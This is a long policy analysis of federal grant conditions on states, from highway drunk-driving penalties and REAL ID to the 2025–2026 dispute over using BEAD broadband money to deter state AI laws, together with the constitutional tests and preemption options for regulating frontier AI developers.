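In 1998 Congress chose a softer penalty for states that lacked either of two other drunk-driving laws, one prohibiting open alcohol containers in the passenger area of a car and the other setting minimum punishments for repeat drunk drivers. For each conforming law it lacked, a state had to move 1.5% of its main highway funds to safety programs, and 3% from October 2002. The rate is now 2.5%.

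The next table shows how many jurisdictions had conforming laws. The figures up to 2002 come from GAO and include the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. The 2026 figures follow from the list of penalized states in FHWA's *Apportionment of Federal-Aid Highway Program Funds for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which includes the District but not Puerto Rico.

| Required law | 1998 | October 2000 | October 2002 | Fiscal year 2026 |
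|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open containers | 14 | 31 | 37 | 39 |
| Repeat offenders | 5 | 24 | 33 | 30 |

Both laws spread quickly before the first transfers in October 2000, more slowly over the next two years, and hardly at all since 2002. Twelve states, including Ohio, Virginia and Tennessee, still lack a conforming open-container law and must together transfer $207.7 million this fiscal year. Ohio was not on the earlier list in FHWA's *N 4510.765*, so a state can also fall out of compliance.

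A state that fails the federal criteria may still have an open-container law. The criteria cover passengers as well as drivers, so a law that applies only to drivers does not meet them. Hwang and Berry (2019), in *Deterring Drunk Driving*, count 43 states with some kind of open-container law, more than meet the federal criteria.

Most of the money stayed in road building. GAO found that the two penalties transferred $361 million in fiscal years 2001 and 2002, and that the affected states put about 69% of it into construction projects that removed road hazards. These projects could cover almost any unsafe stretch of road or bridge. Officials in Georgia and Texas told GAO that the penalties had helped get their laws passed. New York officials said the amounts were too small to interest the legislature and the transfers had become a bureaucratic exercise.

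Congress also made it harder for state safety officials to argue for the laws it wanted by prohibiting them from using federal transportation money to lobby their legislatures. Some officials took this to mean they could not raise the subject unless a legislator asked first.

### REAL ID

The REAL ID Act gave states three years, until May 2008, to meet its standards for driver's licenses. States had to check applicants' documents, link their databases and redesign their cards. The Department of Homeland Security estimated the states' costs at $3.9 billion, and federal grants covered only a small part of that. By 2009 about half the states had passed laws or resolutions against the act.

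The government repeatedly postponed enforcement. If it had enforced the act on time, it would have turned away millions of airline passengers, who could have blamed Washington as easily as their own state. Every state was issuing compliant licenses by 2020, but airport enforcement began only on May 7, 2025, 20 years after the act passed. Officers still let travelers without compliant identification fly after extra checks, which have cost $45 since February 2026.

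REAL ID was slow partly because it required more work than passing a short traffic law, and partly because of its penalty. Few voters directly notice a highway grant lost from their state's budget, but they would notice being refused boarding on a flight, so federal officials had strong reasons not to carry out the threat.

### Working out whether to comply

Suppose a state receives $600 million a year in highway money and faces an 8% penalty. Refusing would cost it $48 million a year. (In practice the percentage applies only to the largest programs. Iowa, with a total of $691 million in fiscal year 2025, would lose $46.1 million.)

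Complying also has drawbacks. A higher drinking age reduces beer tax revenue, requires some policing and annoys bar owners and young voters. Suppose the governor and legislature consider these drawbacks, minus any benefit they see in the law, as bad as losing $10 million a year. If they are certain that refusing would lose them the $48 million, they should comply, because that loss is far larger.

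They may doubt that the federal government will impose the penalty. The expected loss is then $48 million multiplied by the chance that it does.

| Chance of withholding | Expected loss per year | Comply if the cost is $10 million? | Comply if the cost is $30 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $48 million | Yes | Yes |
| 75% | $36 million | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | $24 million | Yes | No |
| 25% | $12 million | Yes | No |
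| 10% | $4.8 million | No | No |

The state should comply whenever the chance of withholding exceeds the cost of complying divided by $48 million, which is about 21% for the cheaper law and 62.5% for the more expensive one. Doubling the penalty would have the same effect as doubling the chance of withholding, but a larger penalty may be harder to carry out because the state's representatives in Congress will fight harder to stop it.

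The terms for returning withheld money matter as much. A state that can recover its money by complying four years later loses only the use of it for those years. At 5% interest, waiting four years for $48 million costs about $8.5 million, so a state facing a $10 million cost of compliance might wait. This helps explain why some states passed their drinking-age and 0.08 laws after the first deadline but before the money began to lapse.

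A transfer penalty is weaker still. At 2.5%, the state moves $15 million to safety work. If its officials value a dollar of safety work at 90 cents of the road work they would have chosen, the real loss is $1.5 million. The 8% penalty is 32 times as large, although the percentages look fairly close. A state that dislikes the open-container rule even slightly will keep its old law, as 12 states do.

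### Did the conditions cause adoption?

Public opinion about drunk driving was changing in the 1980s, and activists such as Mothers Against Drunk Driving lobbied in every state. Some states would have changed their laws without federal pressure. Hwang and Berry note that the more innovative states had passed the four drunk-driving laws before the federal government intervened. The conditions therefore mainly affected the states that adopted the laws later.

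For those states the evidence is strong. States' adoptions of the higher drinking age clustered around the 1986 deadline, and seven legislatures included repeal clauses tied to the federal act. States adopted the 0.08 limit several times faster once a penalty replaced a reward. Conversely, more than half the states with helmet laws weakened or repealed them within three years of losing the federal incentive to keep them.

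James Macinko and Diana Silver compared seven drunk-driving laws between 1980 and 2010, as Claims Journal's *Driver Age and Neighboring States Best Predictor of Drunk Driving Law Adoption* (2015) reports. Only two, the 0.08 blood alcohol limit and the lower limit for young drivers, were adopted by every state, and federal action prompted both. The laws of neighboring states predicted adoption, but the governor's party did not. Without federal action, states copy their neighbors, as they have with frontier AI laws, but laws rarely spread to all 50 states this way.

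The evidence that federally prompted laws saved lives is weaker. NHTSA estimated that the drinking age of 21 had saved 21,887 lives through 2002, but that figure combines states that wanted the law with states that passed it for the money. Miron and Tetelbaum separated the two groups. They followed deaths among people aged 18 to 20 in every state from 1976 to 2005, allowing for each state's existing trend and for nationwide changes. Across all states, a drinking age of 21 was associated with about 8% fewer deaths. Among states that raised the age in 1985 or later, under federal pressure, the reduction was under 1%.

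The study attributes the national result to states that acted on their own. Those states may have enforced the law more strictly or taken other measures at the same time, and even there the effect had mostly faded within two years. The estimate for the pressured states is imprecise, with a margin of error from about an 8% fall in deaths to a 6% rise, so the law could have worked nearly as well there as elsewhere. The study therefore weakens confident claims of lives saved, but it does not prove that the condition failed.

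A uniform drinking age may have saved some lives, whatever the best age is. Miron and Tetelbaum cite work by Lovenheim and Slemrod, who found that differing drinking ages increased deaths where young people lived close to a place with a lower age. A single age removes the reason to drive across the border to drink.

The evidence for the 0.08 limit is more consistent. *The Effectiveness of Drinking and Driving Policies for Different Alcohol-Related Fatalities* cites several studies in which lowering the limit from 0.10 to 0.08 reduced alcohol-related deaths by 5% to 16%. But GAO's *Highway Safety* (1999), published while Congress was considering the penalty, found no conclusive evidence that the limit worked by itself, only strong indications that it worked together with other drunk-driving laws, such as swift license suspension. The condition Congress enacted in 2000 required only the limit.

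### Why road signs did not cost states their money

The Federal Highway Administration's list of penalties includes trucks, billboards, junkyards and alcohol, but not traffic signs. The 10% penalty in the 1966 act once covered signs, because it backed the traffic control standard as well as the helmet standard. Livingston notes that in 1976 Congress removed the power to withhold construction money over any of those standards. Motorcyclists had won a fight over helmets, and the change they won also removed the strongest penalty for nonconforming signs.

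Federal officials can still refuse to pay for a project whose signs do not conform to the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). This gives them some leverage over the new signs on a rebuilt highway but very little over an old sign on a county road that receives no federal money.

A larger penalty would also be hard to apply fairly. A state either sets its drinking age at 21 or doesn't, but it has hundreds of thousands of signs, and some are always faded, missing or out of date. A federal official would have to decide how many bad signs justify a cut, and the cut would leave the state with less money to replace them.

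Little federal pressure was needed to make road signs uniform, because states gain from matching signs and engineers fear lawsuits. When the federal government has asked for something expensive, it has usually backed down after complaints about cost, as it did over replacing dim signs and converting signs to metric.

### What the successful conditions shared

The drinking age and the 0.08 limit are each a single number that a legislature can enact in a few lines. The repeat-offender rule originally required license suspension, restrictions on the offender's vehicles, an assessment for alcohol abuse and a minimum sentence, and it has more holdouts than the open-container rule despite an identical penalty. REAL ID required new computer systems and took much longer than the drinking age or the 0.08 limit. Because the successful laws were simple, a federal lawyer could also check compliance by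 reading the statute. A similar condition on AI could require states to make frontier developers publish a safety framework, but checking whether the frameworks were any good would be more like measuring drivers' speeds in Montana.

However, the easy checks only show what a state's law says, and states often passed the laws Congress wanted but did little to enforce them. Miron and Tetelbaum cite evidence that police enforced the drinking age so little that differences in enforcement would not affect their results.

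In both successes the penalty was modest, at most 10% of the affected funds. States took the threat seriously because the statute set the percentages and dates, and no federal official had to decide whether to punish anyone. The helmet penalty was as large by law, but enforcement was left to a secretary who waited eight years to start proceedings, and Congress then changed its mind.

Congress drops funding conditions when enough voters object. Most Americans favored a drinking age of 21, and the people who lost the right to drink were young and voted less than their parents. Congress has kept that condition for more than 40 years, although any state could restore a lower age if it were willing to lose the money. Motorcyclists were few but organized, and they pressed state governments until most helmet laws were repealed or weakened. Drivers disliked the 55 mph limit more as the oil crisis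 receded, and Congress repealed it after 21 years.

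## Grant conditions aimed at state AI laws: the broadband money dispute

The highway conditions that worked specified a law for states to pass. In 2025 and 2026 federal officials instead tried to use money from BEAD, the broadband program that Congress created in 2021, to keep states from passing or enforcing AI laws. By early December 2026 no state appeared to have lost any money over an AI law, but some legislators had withdrawn bills for fear of losing it.

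### The five tests in *Dole*

South Dakota let 19-year-olds buy weak beer when Congress passed the drinking-age law of 1984. The state sued the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, and lost 7–2 in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Chief Justice Rehnquist's opinion set out five limits on grant conditions, which courts still apply.

The spending must serve the general welfare. Courts mostly leave that judgment to Congress, and nobody seriously doubted that safer roads qualified.

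Congress must also state the condition clearly, so that a state knows what it is agreeing to. The drinking-age law named one age and set a date and a percentage for each stage of the penalty.

The condition must relate to the purpose of the money. Congress pays for highways partly so that people can travel safely, and differing drinking ages gave young people a reason to drive across state lines to drink. Justice O'Connor, dissenting, thought this link too loose because the law stopped teenagers from drinking even when they weren't going to drive, and because teenagers caused only a small part of the drunk-driving problem. She would have let Congress tell states how to build highways with its money, but not use the money to regulate drinking.

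No other part of the Constitution may forbid the condition. South Dakota relied on the Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition and left the control of alcohol largely to the states. Rehnquist answered that this requirement only stops Congress from paying states to do something unconstitutional, such as discriminating by race, and that a state violates nobody's rights by raising its drinking age.

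Finally, the offer must not be so large that a state has no real choice. South Dakota stood to lose 5% of certain highway funds, which Rehnquist called "relatively mild encouragement".

### When pressure becomes compulsion

In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court for the first time found a condition on federal grants to states too coercive. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required states to extend Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, to most adults below 133% of the poverty line. A state that refused could lose the entire federal share of its Medicaid funding, including the part that paid for existing patients. Seven justices considered that penalty unconstitutional.

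Chief Justice Roberts compared the shares of their budgets that states stood to lose. Medicaid made up more than 20% of the average state's spending, and federal money covered between 50% and 83% of that, so a state that refused risked losing more than 10% of its whole budget. South Dakota had risked less than half of 1%. Roberts called the Medicaid threat "a gun to the head", but he did not say where between those two figures pressure becomes compulsion, and the Court has not said since.

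Roberts also thought that states, which had built their Medicaid programs over decades, could not have foreseen that Congress would one day make the old money depend on joining what was really a new program. The Court let the government withhold only the new money. With their existing funding safe, many states refused to expand Medicaid, and ten still had not done so in 2025.

### Conditions that Congress did not write

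Congress wrote the conditions in both of those cases, but the broadband conditions come from the president and an agency. The Constitution gives the power to spend to Congress, and an agency has only the authority that a statute gives it. So a condition fails unless a state can find it in the statute or in a rule that the statute clearly lets the agency make, even if Congress could have imposed the same condition.

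Courts considered this argument after 2017, when the Justice Department required cities and states that took federal police grants to help immigration officers, for instance by warning them before releasing a prisoner. Congress distributes those grants by formula. Most appeals courts that heard the cases rejected the conditions because no statute authorized them, but the Second Circuit, in New York, upheld them in 2020.

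A similar case arose over transportation grants. In April 2025 the transportation secretary told states they had to cooperate with immigration enforcement to receive the grants. Twenty states sued, and in June a federal judge in Rhode Island blocked the condition for those states. He found that Congress had appropriated the money for transportation and had not authorized the secretary to attach immigration terms.

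### The ten-year halt

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate was to consider the bill under reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a budget bill but excludes provisions with little effect on federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on enforcing those laws would probably not have qualified.

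Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore turned the ban into a grant condition. His version added $500 million to BEAD and required states that wanted a share to pause their AI laws. Cruz said only the new $500 million was at risk, while Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on his committee, argued that the wording could put the program's whole $42.45 billion at risk.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, where musicians had won a law against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version of the halt with exceptions and then abandoned it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the halt from the bill. Cruz, who had backed the halt, was among the 99, so fewer than 99 senators opposed the idea itself. But almost no senator would defend the version in the bill once the compromise had collapsed.

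### The December 2025 order

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that tied BEAD broadband money to state AI laws again, this time without Congress. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered problematic. It also put other grant programs at risk.

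The BEAD part concerns *non-deployment funds*, the money left in each state's allocation after the state has paid for building networks. This pool grew to about $21 billion because of a policy change in June 2025. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, dropped its preference for fiber-optic cable and let cheaper satellite and wireless providers compete. It made every state choose its providers again, including Louisiana, Delaware and Nevada, which already had approved final plans. It also withdrew its approval for uses other than construction, such as computer-skills classes.

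The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a notice on this money. States with "onerous" AI laws were to be "ineligible for non-deployment funds, to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" (quoted in McGrail, 2026, *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*). McGrail is a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, and a former adviser in the Biden Commerce Department.

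The order does not define "onerous". It asked for a list that included, at least, laws that make AI models alter truthful output and laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. California's SB 53 requires safety frameworks, which a hostile official could call forced disclosure and another could call ordinary safety regulation.

### Guidance that did not come

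The Commerce Department missed the March deadline. In February, NTIA's chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, had said the agency was trying to narrow the definition of an onerous law. Also in February, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate committee that states would keep and use their remaining money, according to *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*, an article by the government relations firm Stateside. He did not explain how this fit with an order that would deny some states the money.

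Legislators from both parties wanted NTIA to release the funds. Three Republican senators wrote in March to ask for another round of construction. NTIA's administrator, Arielle Roth, promised a House subcommittee on June 30 that guidance would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

A September 3 notice said that NTIA will use part of the $21 billion for a new round of construction to reach homes and businesses that the first round missed. According to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026), the agency left all other uses to "subsequent guidance". Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* noted that this guidance will also have to specify which states cannot have the money because of their AI laws.

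That may take until the middle of 2027. An NTIA spokesperson told the trade publication Broadband Breakfast that the agency first wants to know what the new round will cost. The schedule in Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) allows up to 97 days to settle which addresses are eligible, 90 for bidding and 90 for federal approval. A process that began on the day of the notice and used all 277 days would end on June 7, 2027.

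The new round also shrinks the pool. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that it could cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion. The order makes states ineligible only for non-deployment funds, so a state with an onerous AI law could presumably still take part in the construction round. If so, NTIA could not use the money it spends on that round as leverage over AI laws.

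Six senators from both parties were pressing NTIA again on September 30 (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*), and states were still waiting. No guidance on AI laws appears to have come out since. The Commerce Department also does not appear to have published its list of state laws, which was due on the same day in March.

### What legislatures did while they waited

The threat worked in Louisiana without any guidance. Senator Jay Luneau, a Democrat, dropped a bill on insurance companies' use of AI after learning it might endanger the state's broadband money. Representative Vincent Cox, a Republican, withdrew two bills after Governor Jeff Landry told him administration officials opposed them. One would have restricted commercial use of AI copies of a person's voice or likeness, and the other would have made employers disclose when they use AI to automate work. Cox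 still liked his bills but told reporters "our rural parishes need broadband", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026).

Missouri lawmakers hesitated over AI bills because of about $900 million in BEAD money. As with the highway penalties, even a vague threat could be enough to stop a bill. If a legislator thinks a bill is worth $10 million to the state, dropping it is the better choice whenever the chance of a $900 million penalty exceeds about 1.1%. Because "onerous" was undefined, few legislators could be sure that the chance was lower than that. A clear published list would have shown many of them that their bills were safe.

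The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children or prevent fraud. At least two of the three Louisiana bills look like consumer or worker protection, so either officials read that exception narrowly or the legislators had not heard of it. None of the three bills concerned catastrophic risk.

The frontier safety laws mostly survived. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in the same month as the order. The Illinois legislature passed the strictest of the three laws almost unanimously. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the threat, telling the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent". ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), the Associated Press story from June, reports that state legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. The White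 House had given no sign by then of withholding money from anyone.

Utah's frontier bill is the main exception, and the pressure there came directly from the White House. Utah and Louisiana have Republican governors and legislatures, which have more reason than Illinois's leaders to avoid a public fight with the administration, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the money rather than party loyalty.

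### Condition 50 is a different term

California also fought over BEAD conditions in 2026, but its dispute was about laws on internet service, and the money was a construction grant. In November 2025, NTIA added Condition 50 to the agreement a state must accept to get its grant. Under this condition, the state promises not to enforce laws that regulate the price or terms of broadband, or *net neutrality* laws, against any company that receives BEAD money through it (NTIA, 2025). Net neutrality laws stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular sites or charging them for priority.

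| | The December 2025 AI order | Condition 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Non-deployment funds, about $21 billion nationally | Construction grants, $1.42 billion in California |
| State laws affected | "Onerous" AI laws, still undefined | Laws on broadband prices, net neutrality and similar matters |
| What a state must do | Unsettled | Not enforce those laws against funded companies |
| Status in December 2026 | No guidance | Part of the grant agreements |

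Condition 50 covers a funded company and its affiliates everywhere in the state, not only in the places that BEAD pays to connect. It lasts until ten years after the year in which the company's grant closes. Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, puts the total at 14 years and notes that the exemption would cover laws the state has not passed yet. Most of California's money is due to go to Comcast, AT&T, Verizon, Amazon and SpaceX's Starlink, so the exemption would apply to several of the country's largest providers.

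NTIA argues that price and net neutrality rules discourage investment and raise costs, and that a company burdened by them elsewhere in the state might default on its BEAD project. It also argues that because Congress barred NTIA from regulating broadband prices, letting states do so would contradict Congress's intent. The first argument at least concerns whether the networks get built, but the second is weak because Congress often denies a power to a federal agency and leaves it with the states.

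Under the agreement, the companies that gain from the condition also help enforce it. States must copy a set paragraph into every contract, which gives the company a right it can assert against the state. NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), a memo to the companies, advises them not to sign a contract that changes the paragraph and to report any state that tries to change it. The highway penalties relied instead on federal lawyers to read state statutes.

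New York law caps the price of broadband for low-income households. Asked about the law, the state's broadband office told Broadband Breakfast that all providers must follow applicable laws, including the price cap (*NTIA to BEAD Winners*). New York signed the grant agreement anyway, according to Community Networks, a site that supports locally owned networks.

California had already given way once, in 2025, when Assemblywoman Tasha Boerner withdrew a bill that would have required providers to offer a $15 plan after she learned that it might endanger the state's $1.86 billion BEAD allocation. The state received formal notice of its $1.42 billion grant on August 31, 2026, and had until November 1 to accept. *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality* (Keith, 2026) reported that consumer groups led by The Utility Reform Network urged the state in October not to take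 the money unless NTIA removed Condition 50. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that opposes the condition, estimated that it could cost Californians between $5 billion and $16 billion in benefits through 2040, which is more than three times the grant even at the low end.

California accepted the grant but rejected its conditions. John Reynolds, president of the California Public Utilities Commission, wrote in a letter dated November 2 that the agency did not read the conditions as requiring the state to stop enforcing its laws. The commission will not sign contracts with providers until it settles the disagreement with NTIA. Three days after the letter, Neenan (2026) reported in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* that the administration was giving it little weight. About 270,000 homes and businesses are due to get service through the grant, and their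 connections now depend on resolving the disagreement.

California was the last state to accept its grant (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). Every state has now taken money that carries Condition 50, within a year of NTIA adding it. Formal acceptance was as fast as for the best conditions on highway grants. But two of the states with the most to lose have said publicly that their laws still apply, and no court has yet decided whether a provider can enforce the condition against them.

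Separately, California could still lose roughly $440 million under the AI order if the Commerce Department counted SB 53 as onerous. That is about how much the state's allocation exceeds its construction grant.

### The order under the legal tests

McGrail opposes the order but expects it to pass most of the tests in *Dole*. Promoting AI plausibly serves the general welfare. A state that leaves AI unregulated violates nobody's constitutional rights, so no other constitutional provision bars the condition. *Murphy* doesn't help the states either, since they can refuse the money.

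The coercion argument is also weak for most states. McGrail calculates that the states with the most at stake would lose about 2% to 3% of a year's budget. West Virginia would lose roughly $570 million, about 2.8% of its $20.4 billion budget. That is more than five times the share South Dakota risked and about a quarter of the share in *NFIB*. West Virginia would lose the money only once, while the Medicaid loss in *NFIB* would have recurred every year. Spread over four years, West Virginia's loss is 0.7% a year. The order also does not affect existing construction grants.

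The states could also raise Roberts's other concern, that a condition added late can surprise them. They wrote their plans under 2022 rules that had no provisions on AI laws, and NTIA had approved many of their initial proposals. But most had not yet received the remaining money, so they would lose an expected grant, whereas the states in *NFIB* risked losing funding for a program they were already running.

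The administration argues that state AI laws bear on the program's purpose because AI services create demand for fast networks. If a patchwork of state laws slows those services, fewer people will want the connections that BEAD pays for. The order directed the Commerce Department to explain this threat in its notice. Critics answer that the same reasoning covers anything people do online. McGrail argues that it would let NTIA refuse money to a state with strict cryptocurrency rules, because blockchain applications use networks too. In *Dole*, the condition targeted drunk driving on the roads that the money built. It is harder to see how a Louisiana rule about insurers' software affects whether a rural parish gets a cable.

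The states have a better argument about clear notice. The administration can reply that the notice, once published, will tell states the terms before they decide whether to take the money. McGrail objects that a state must be able to find the condition in the statute or in a rule that the statute clearly authorizes, and the BEAD statute never mentions AI. On that view, whether states have clear notice depends on whether NTIA has the authority to impose the condition.

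The administration bases its claim of authority on broad wording in the act. NTIA may approve a state's plan only if the proposed use of the money is in "the public interest" and serves the act's purposes. The list of permitted uses ends with any use that NTIA considers necessary for the program's goals. Officials could add that NTIA has always attached its own terms. The program's 2022 rules, as described in the Congressional Record (2025), gave priority to projects based partly on their record on federal labor law.

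McGrail's reply starts from the structure of the statute. Congress fixed each state's share by a formula based on how many places lack service. NTIA reviews how a state proposes to spend its share, and if a state fails to use the money, NTIA must redistribute it by the same formula. If NTIA could deny a state its share because it disliked the state's other laws, it could override the formula whenever it wished. The statute uses "public interest" in a sentence about the proposed use of funds, so the phrase most naturally means that the spending must be in the public interest. The labor terms concerned the projects that BEAD paid for.

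Courts also apply rules of interpretation that favor the states here. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political importance. Other rules require clear language before a grant condition binds a state or a federal law displaces a state's traditional powers. General words such as "public interest" probably aren't clear enough to support a $21 billion condition on AI policy.

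The Senate's vote in July 2025 also somewhat weakens the case that NTIA has this power. The administration would be asking a court to find in a 2021 broadband statute a power that Congress considered granting in 2025 and did not grant. If the BEAD statute already let NTIA withhold money over AI laws, Cruz would hardly have needed his provision. However, judges treat failed bills as weak evidence, and his halt was broader than the order because it would have covered nearly all state AI laws.

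The states' greatest difficulty may be getting a court to hear these arguments. The BEAD statute exempts NTIA from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency. The exemption also let NTIA add Condition 50 without public comment. Challenges to NTIA's decisions go to the federal district court in Washington, which must uphold the decisions unless they involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States can argue that this limit doesn't protect decisions that exceed NTIA's authority under the statute, but in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court kept that kind of claim narrow. Courts are more reluctant to bar constitutional claims, so states might have to rely on the *Dole* tests even though their statutory argument is stronger.

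No court appears to have ruled on the funding condition. The Justice Department intervened in xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law, but that suit is not about grants. According to McGrail, state attorneys general were preparing a challenge in January 2026, but a judge has little to review until the administration issues a notice or refuses a state funding. The delay therefore helps the administration legally as well as politically, because legislators can worry about a condition that nobody can yet challenge.

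The critics have the better reading of the statute. The order applies only as far as federal law allows, which may even amount to a concession on this point. If federal law doesn't allow NTIA to withhold the money at all, that part of the order has no effect.

### Paying for the absence of a rule

In 2003, a state could get its highway money by passing a drunk-driving law that met six criteria, and every state that complied ended up with the same limit. The condition on non-deployment funds gives states no text to adopt. A state qualifies if it has no AI law, or none that the Commerce Department considers onerous.

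If every state complied fully, companies would face no state AI rules. That would remove the cost of differing laws, and anyone who thinks state AI rules do more harm than good would consider it a success. But it would not make safety standards uniform, because no standards would remain.

Such a payment can change how the hypothetical states West and East behave. If each state with a strict rule makes both states 2 points safer and loses 1 point of investment when its neighbor is lax, each does best by adopting the rule. Now suppose the federal government pays 2 points to any state without the rule. Each cell of the table lists West's gain first.

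| | East is strict | East is lax |
|---|---|---|
| West is strict | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| West is lax | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each state now gains by dropping the rule whatever the other does, and both end with 2 points instead of the 4 they could have had. The payment creates the investment problem that a grant for strict states would solve. This result assumes that the rule is worth having. If it made nobody safer, the states would lose nothing by dropping it.

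Only some states have complied so far, which is worse for uniformity. Louisiana gave up its bills, while California, New York and Illinois kept their laws. Companies still have to comply with those three states' laws, so Louisiana's withdrawal saved them little on frontier safety. The funding threat mostly removed smaller rules in states willing to comply.

A funding condition that limits how strict states may be can still set a specific standard. Until the early 1980s a few states in the middle of the country had lower truck weight limits than their neighbors, which forced heavy trucks to go around them or carry less. In 1982 Congress required every state to allow trucks of up to 80,000 pounds on interstate highways or lose highway money. The condition made some states relax their rules, but it specified the weight they had to allow. A similar broadband condition would have to specify, for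 example, what a state may require in a safety framework and how quickly it may demand an incident report. Neither the order nor anything the Commerce Department has published does so.

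## Direct federal rules: floors, ceilings and the example of car safety

Congress can also regulate companies directly, as it has done with carmakers since 1966. In 2026 two members of the House proposed doing the same with frontier AI developers. Much of the dispute over their proposals is about what should happen to state laws on the same subjects.

### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides state rules that conflict with it. Congress can say explicitly that a statute overrides state law, which lawyers call *express preemption*. The federal law that deregulated airlines, for example, forbids states from regulating airline prices, routes or services.

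Courts sometimes find that federal law preempts state law even when Congress did not say so. In *field preemption*, federal regulation of a subject is so complete that it leaves states no room to regulate. For example, states may not set their own radiation safety rules for nuclear power plants. In *conflict preemption*, a company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. If Congress ordered AI developers to keep incident reports secret for 30 days and a state ordered them to publish within ten, developers could not do both, and the federal law would preempt the state law.

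Each form needs a federal law to displace state law. A president cannot preempt state laws just by announcing a policy, which is why the December 2025 executive order relied on lawsuits and broadband funding.

### One audit rule as a floor and as a ceiling

Suppose Congress requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year. The table shows how many audits a year a developer would need in states with different rules.

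| The state's own rule | Federal rule is a floor | Federal rule is a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 1 | 1 |
| One audit every two years | 1 | 1 |
| Two audits a year | 2 | 1 |

The choice between a floor and a ceiling matters only where a state wants stricter rules than Congress does. If Congress set a floor of one audit a year and one state required two, a developer that sells the same model everywhere would have to undergo both, so that state's legislature could set the frequency of audits for the whole country. If Congress set a ceiling of one, no state could require more, even if one audit a year turned out to be too few.

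Congress can also set a ceiling without a floor, by barring states from requiring audits and requiring none itself. The ten-year halt on state AI regulation that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have worked roughly this way.

### Two safety laws, signed on the same day

President Johnson signed two safety laws on September 9, 1966. The Highway Safety Act used the threat of lost grants to get states to adopt federal standards, including the ill-fated one on motorcycle helmets. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act required federal officials to write standards for new vehicles and banned the sale of vehicles that did not meet them.

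The laws differ because different people had to act. States, counties and cities owned the roads, and Congress could not order them to write traffic laws. But four companies made nearly all American cars and sold the same models in every state, so Congress could regulate those companies without help from state legislatures.

Direct regulation was fast. Most of the first vehicle standards applied to cars built from January 1, 1968, less than 16 months after the signing, while proceedings over the helmet standard did not start until 1975. But the cars on the road did not become uniform at once, because people kept driving older ones for years.

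Under the vehicle law, when a federal standard covers an aspect of a car's performance, a state may have its own standard for that aspect "only if the standard is identical". The federal rule is thus both a floor and a ceiling. An identical state standard lets the state enforce the rule itself. The clause does not apply where no federal standard covers an aspect of performance, which left room for the state laws on self-driving cars. States may also set higher standards than the federal ones for vehicles they buy for their own use.

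### Lawsuits against carmakers

Congress treated lawsuits differently from state standards. Under the vehicle law, complying with a federal standard does not exempt a carmaker from liability at common law, the judge-made rules under which injured people sue. A jury can therefore find a car defective even though it met every federal requirement.

The Supreme Court narrowed this in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier was hurt when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree, and she argued that Honda should have fitted an airbag. The federal standard at the time required automatic protection in only some new cars and let manufacturers choose between airbags and other devices. The Court ruled five to four that the suit could not proceed, because officials had deliberately chosen to introduce a mix of devices gradually, and a duty to put airbags in every Accord would have defeated that plan.

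In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court let a suit go ahead over a minivan seat that had only a lap belt. Here too the federal standard gave manufacturers a choice, but officials allowed it mainly because shoulder belts in that position cost too much, not because they wanted variety. A federal standard therefore blocks a lawsuit when the manufacturer's freedom to choose was an important aim of the rule. The same question could arise if someone injured by an AI system sued a developer that had followed a federal safety rule.

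### Is a frontier model a road or a car?

Frontier models are like cars in that a few companies make them and offer the same ones in every state. But states decide how their own schools, courts and agencies use AI, much as they decide how people drive on their roads.

The case for regulating AI like cars is clearest for training. A developer cannot sensibly train one model for Illinois and another for Ohio, so any state rule that changes how it trains a model affects buyers everywhere. A federal rule applies directly to the company that decides how to train the model, and states have nothing to build or operate.

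A state agency's use of AI is more like a road than a car. Suppose a welfare department uses a model to flag applications for possible fraud. The state decides whether an employee must check each flag and how an applicant can appeal. A safety standard for the model would not settle those decisions, but Congress could influence them through the federal money that helps pay for welfare. The state could also refuse to buy a model whose developer had not tested it for this job, just as it may insist on safer cars for its own fleet.

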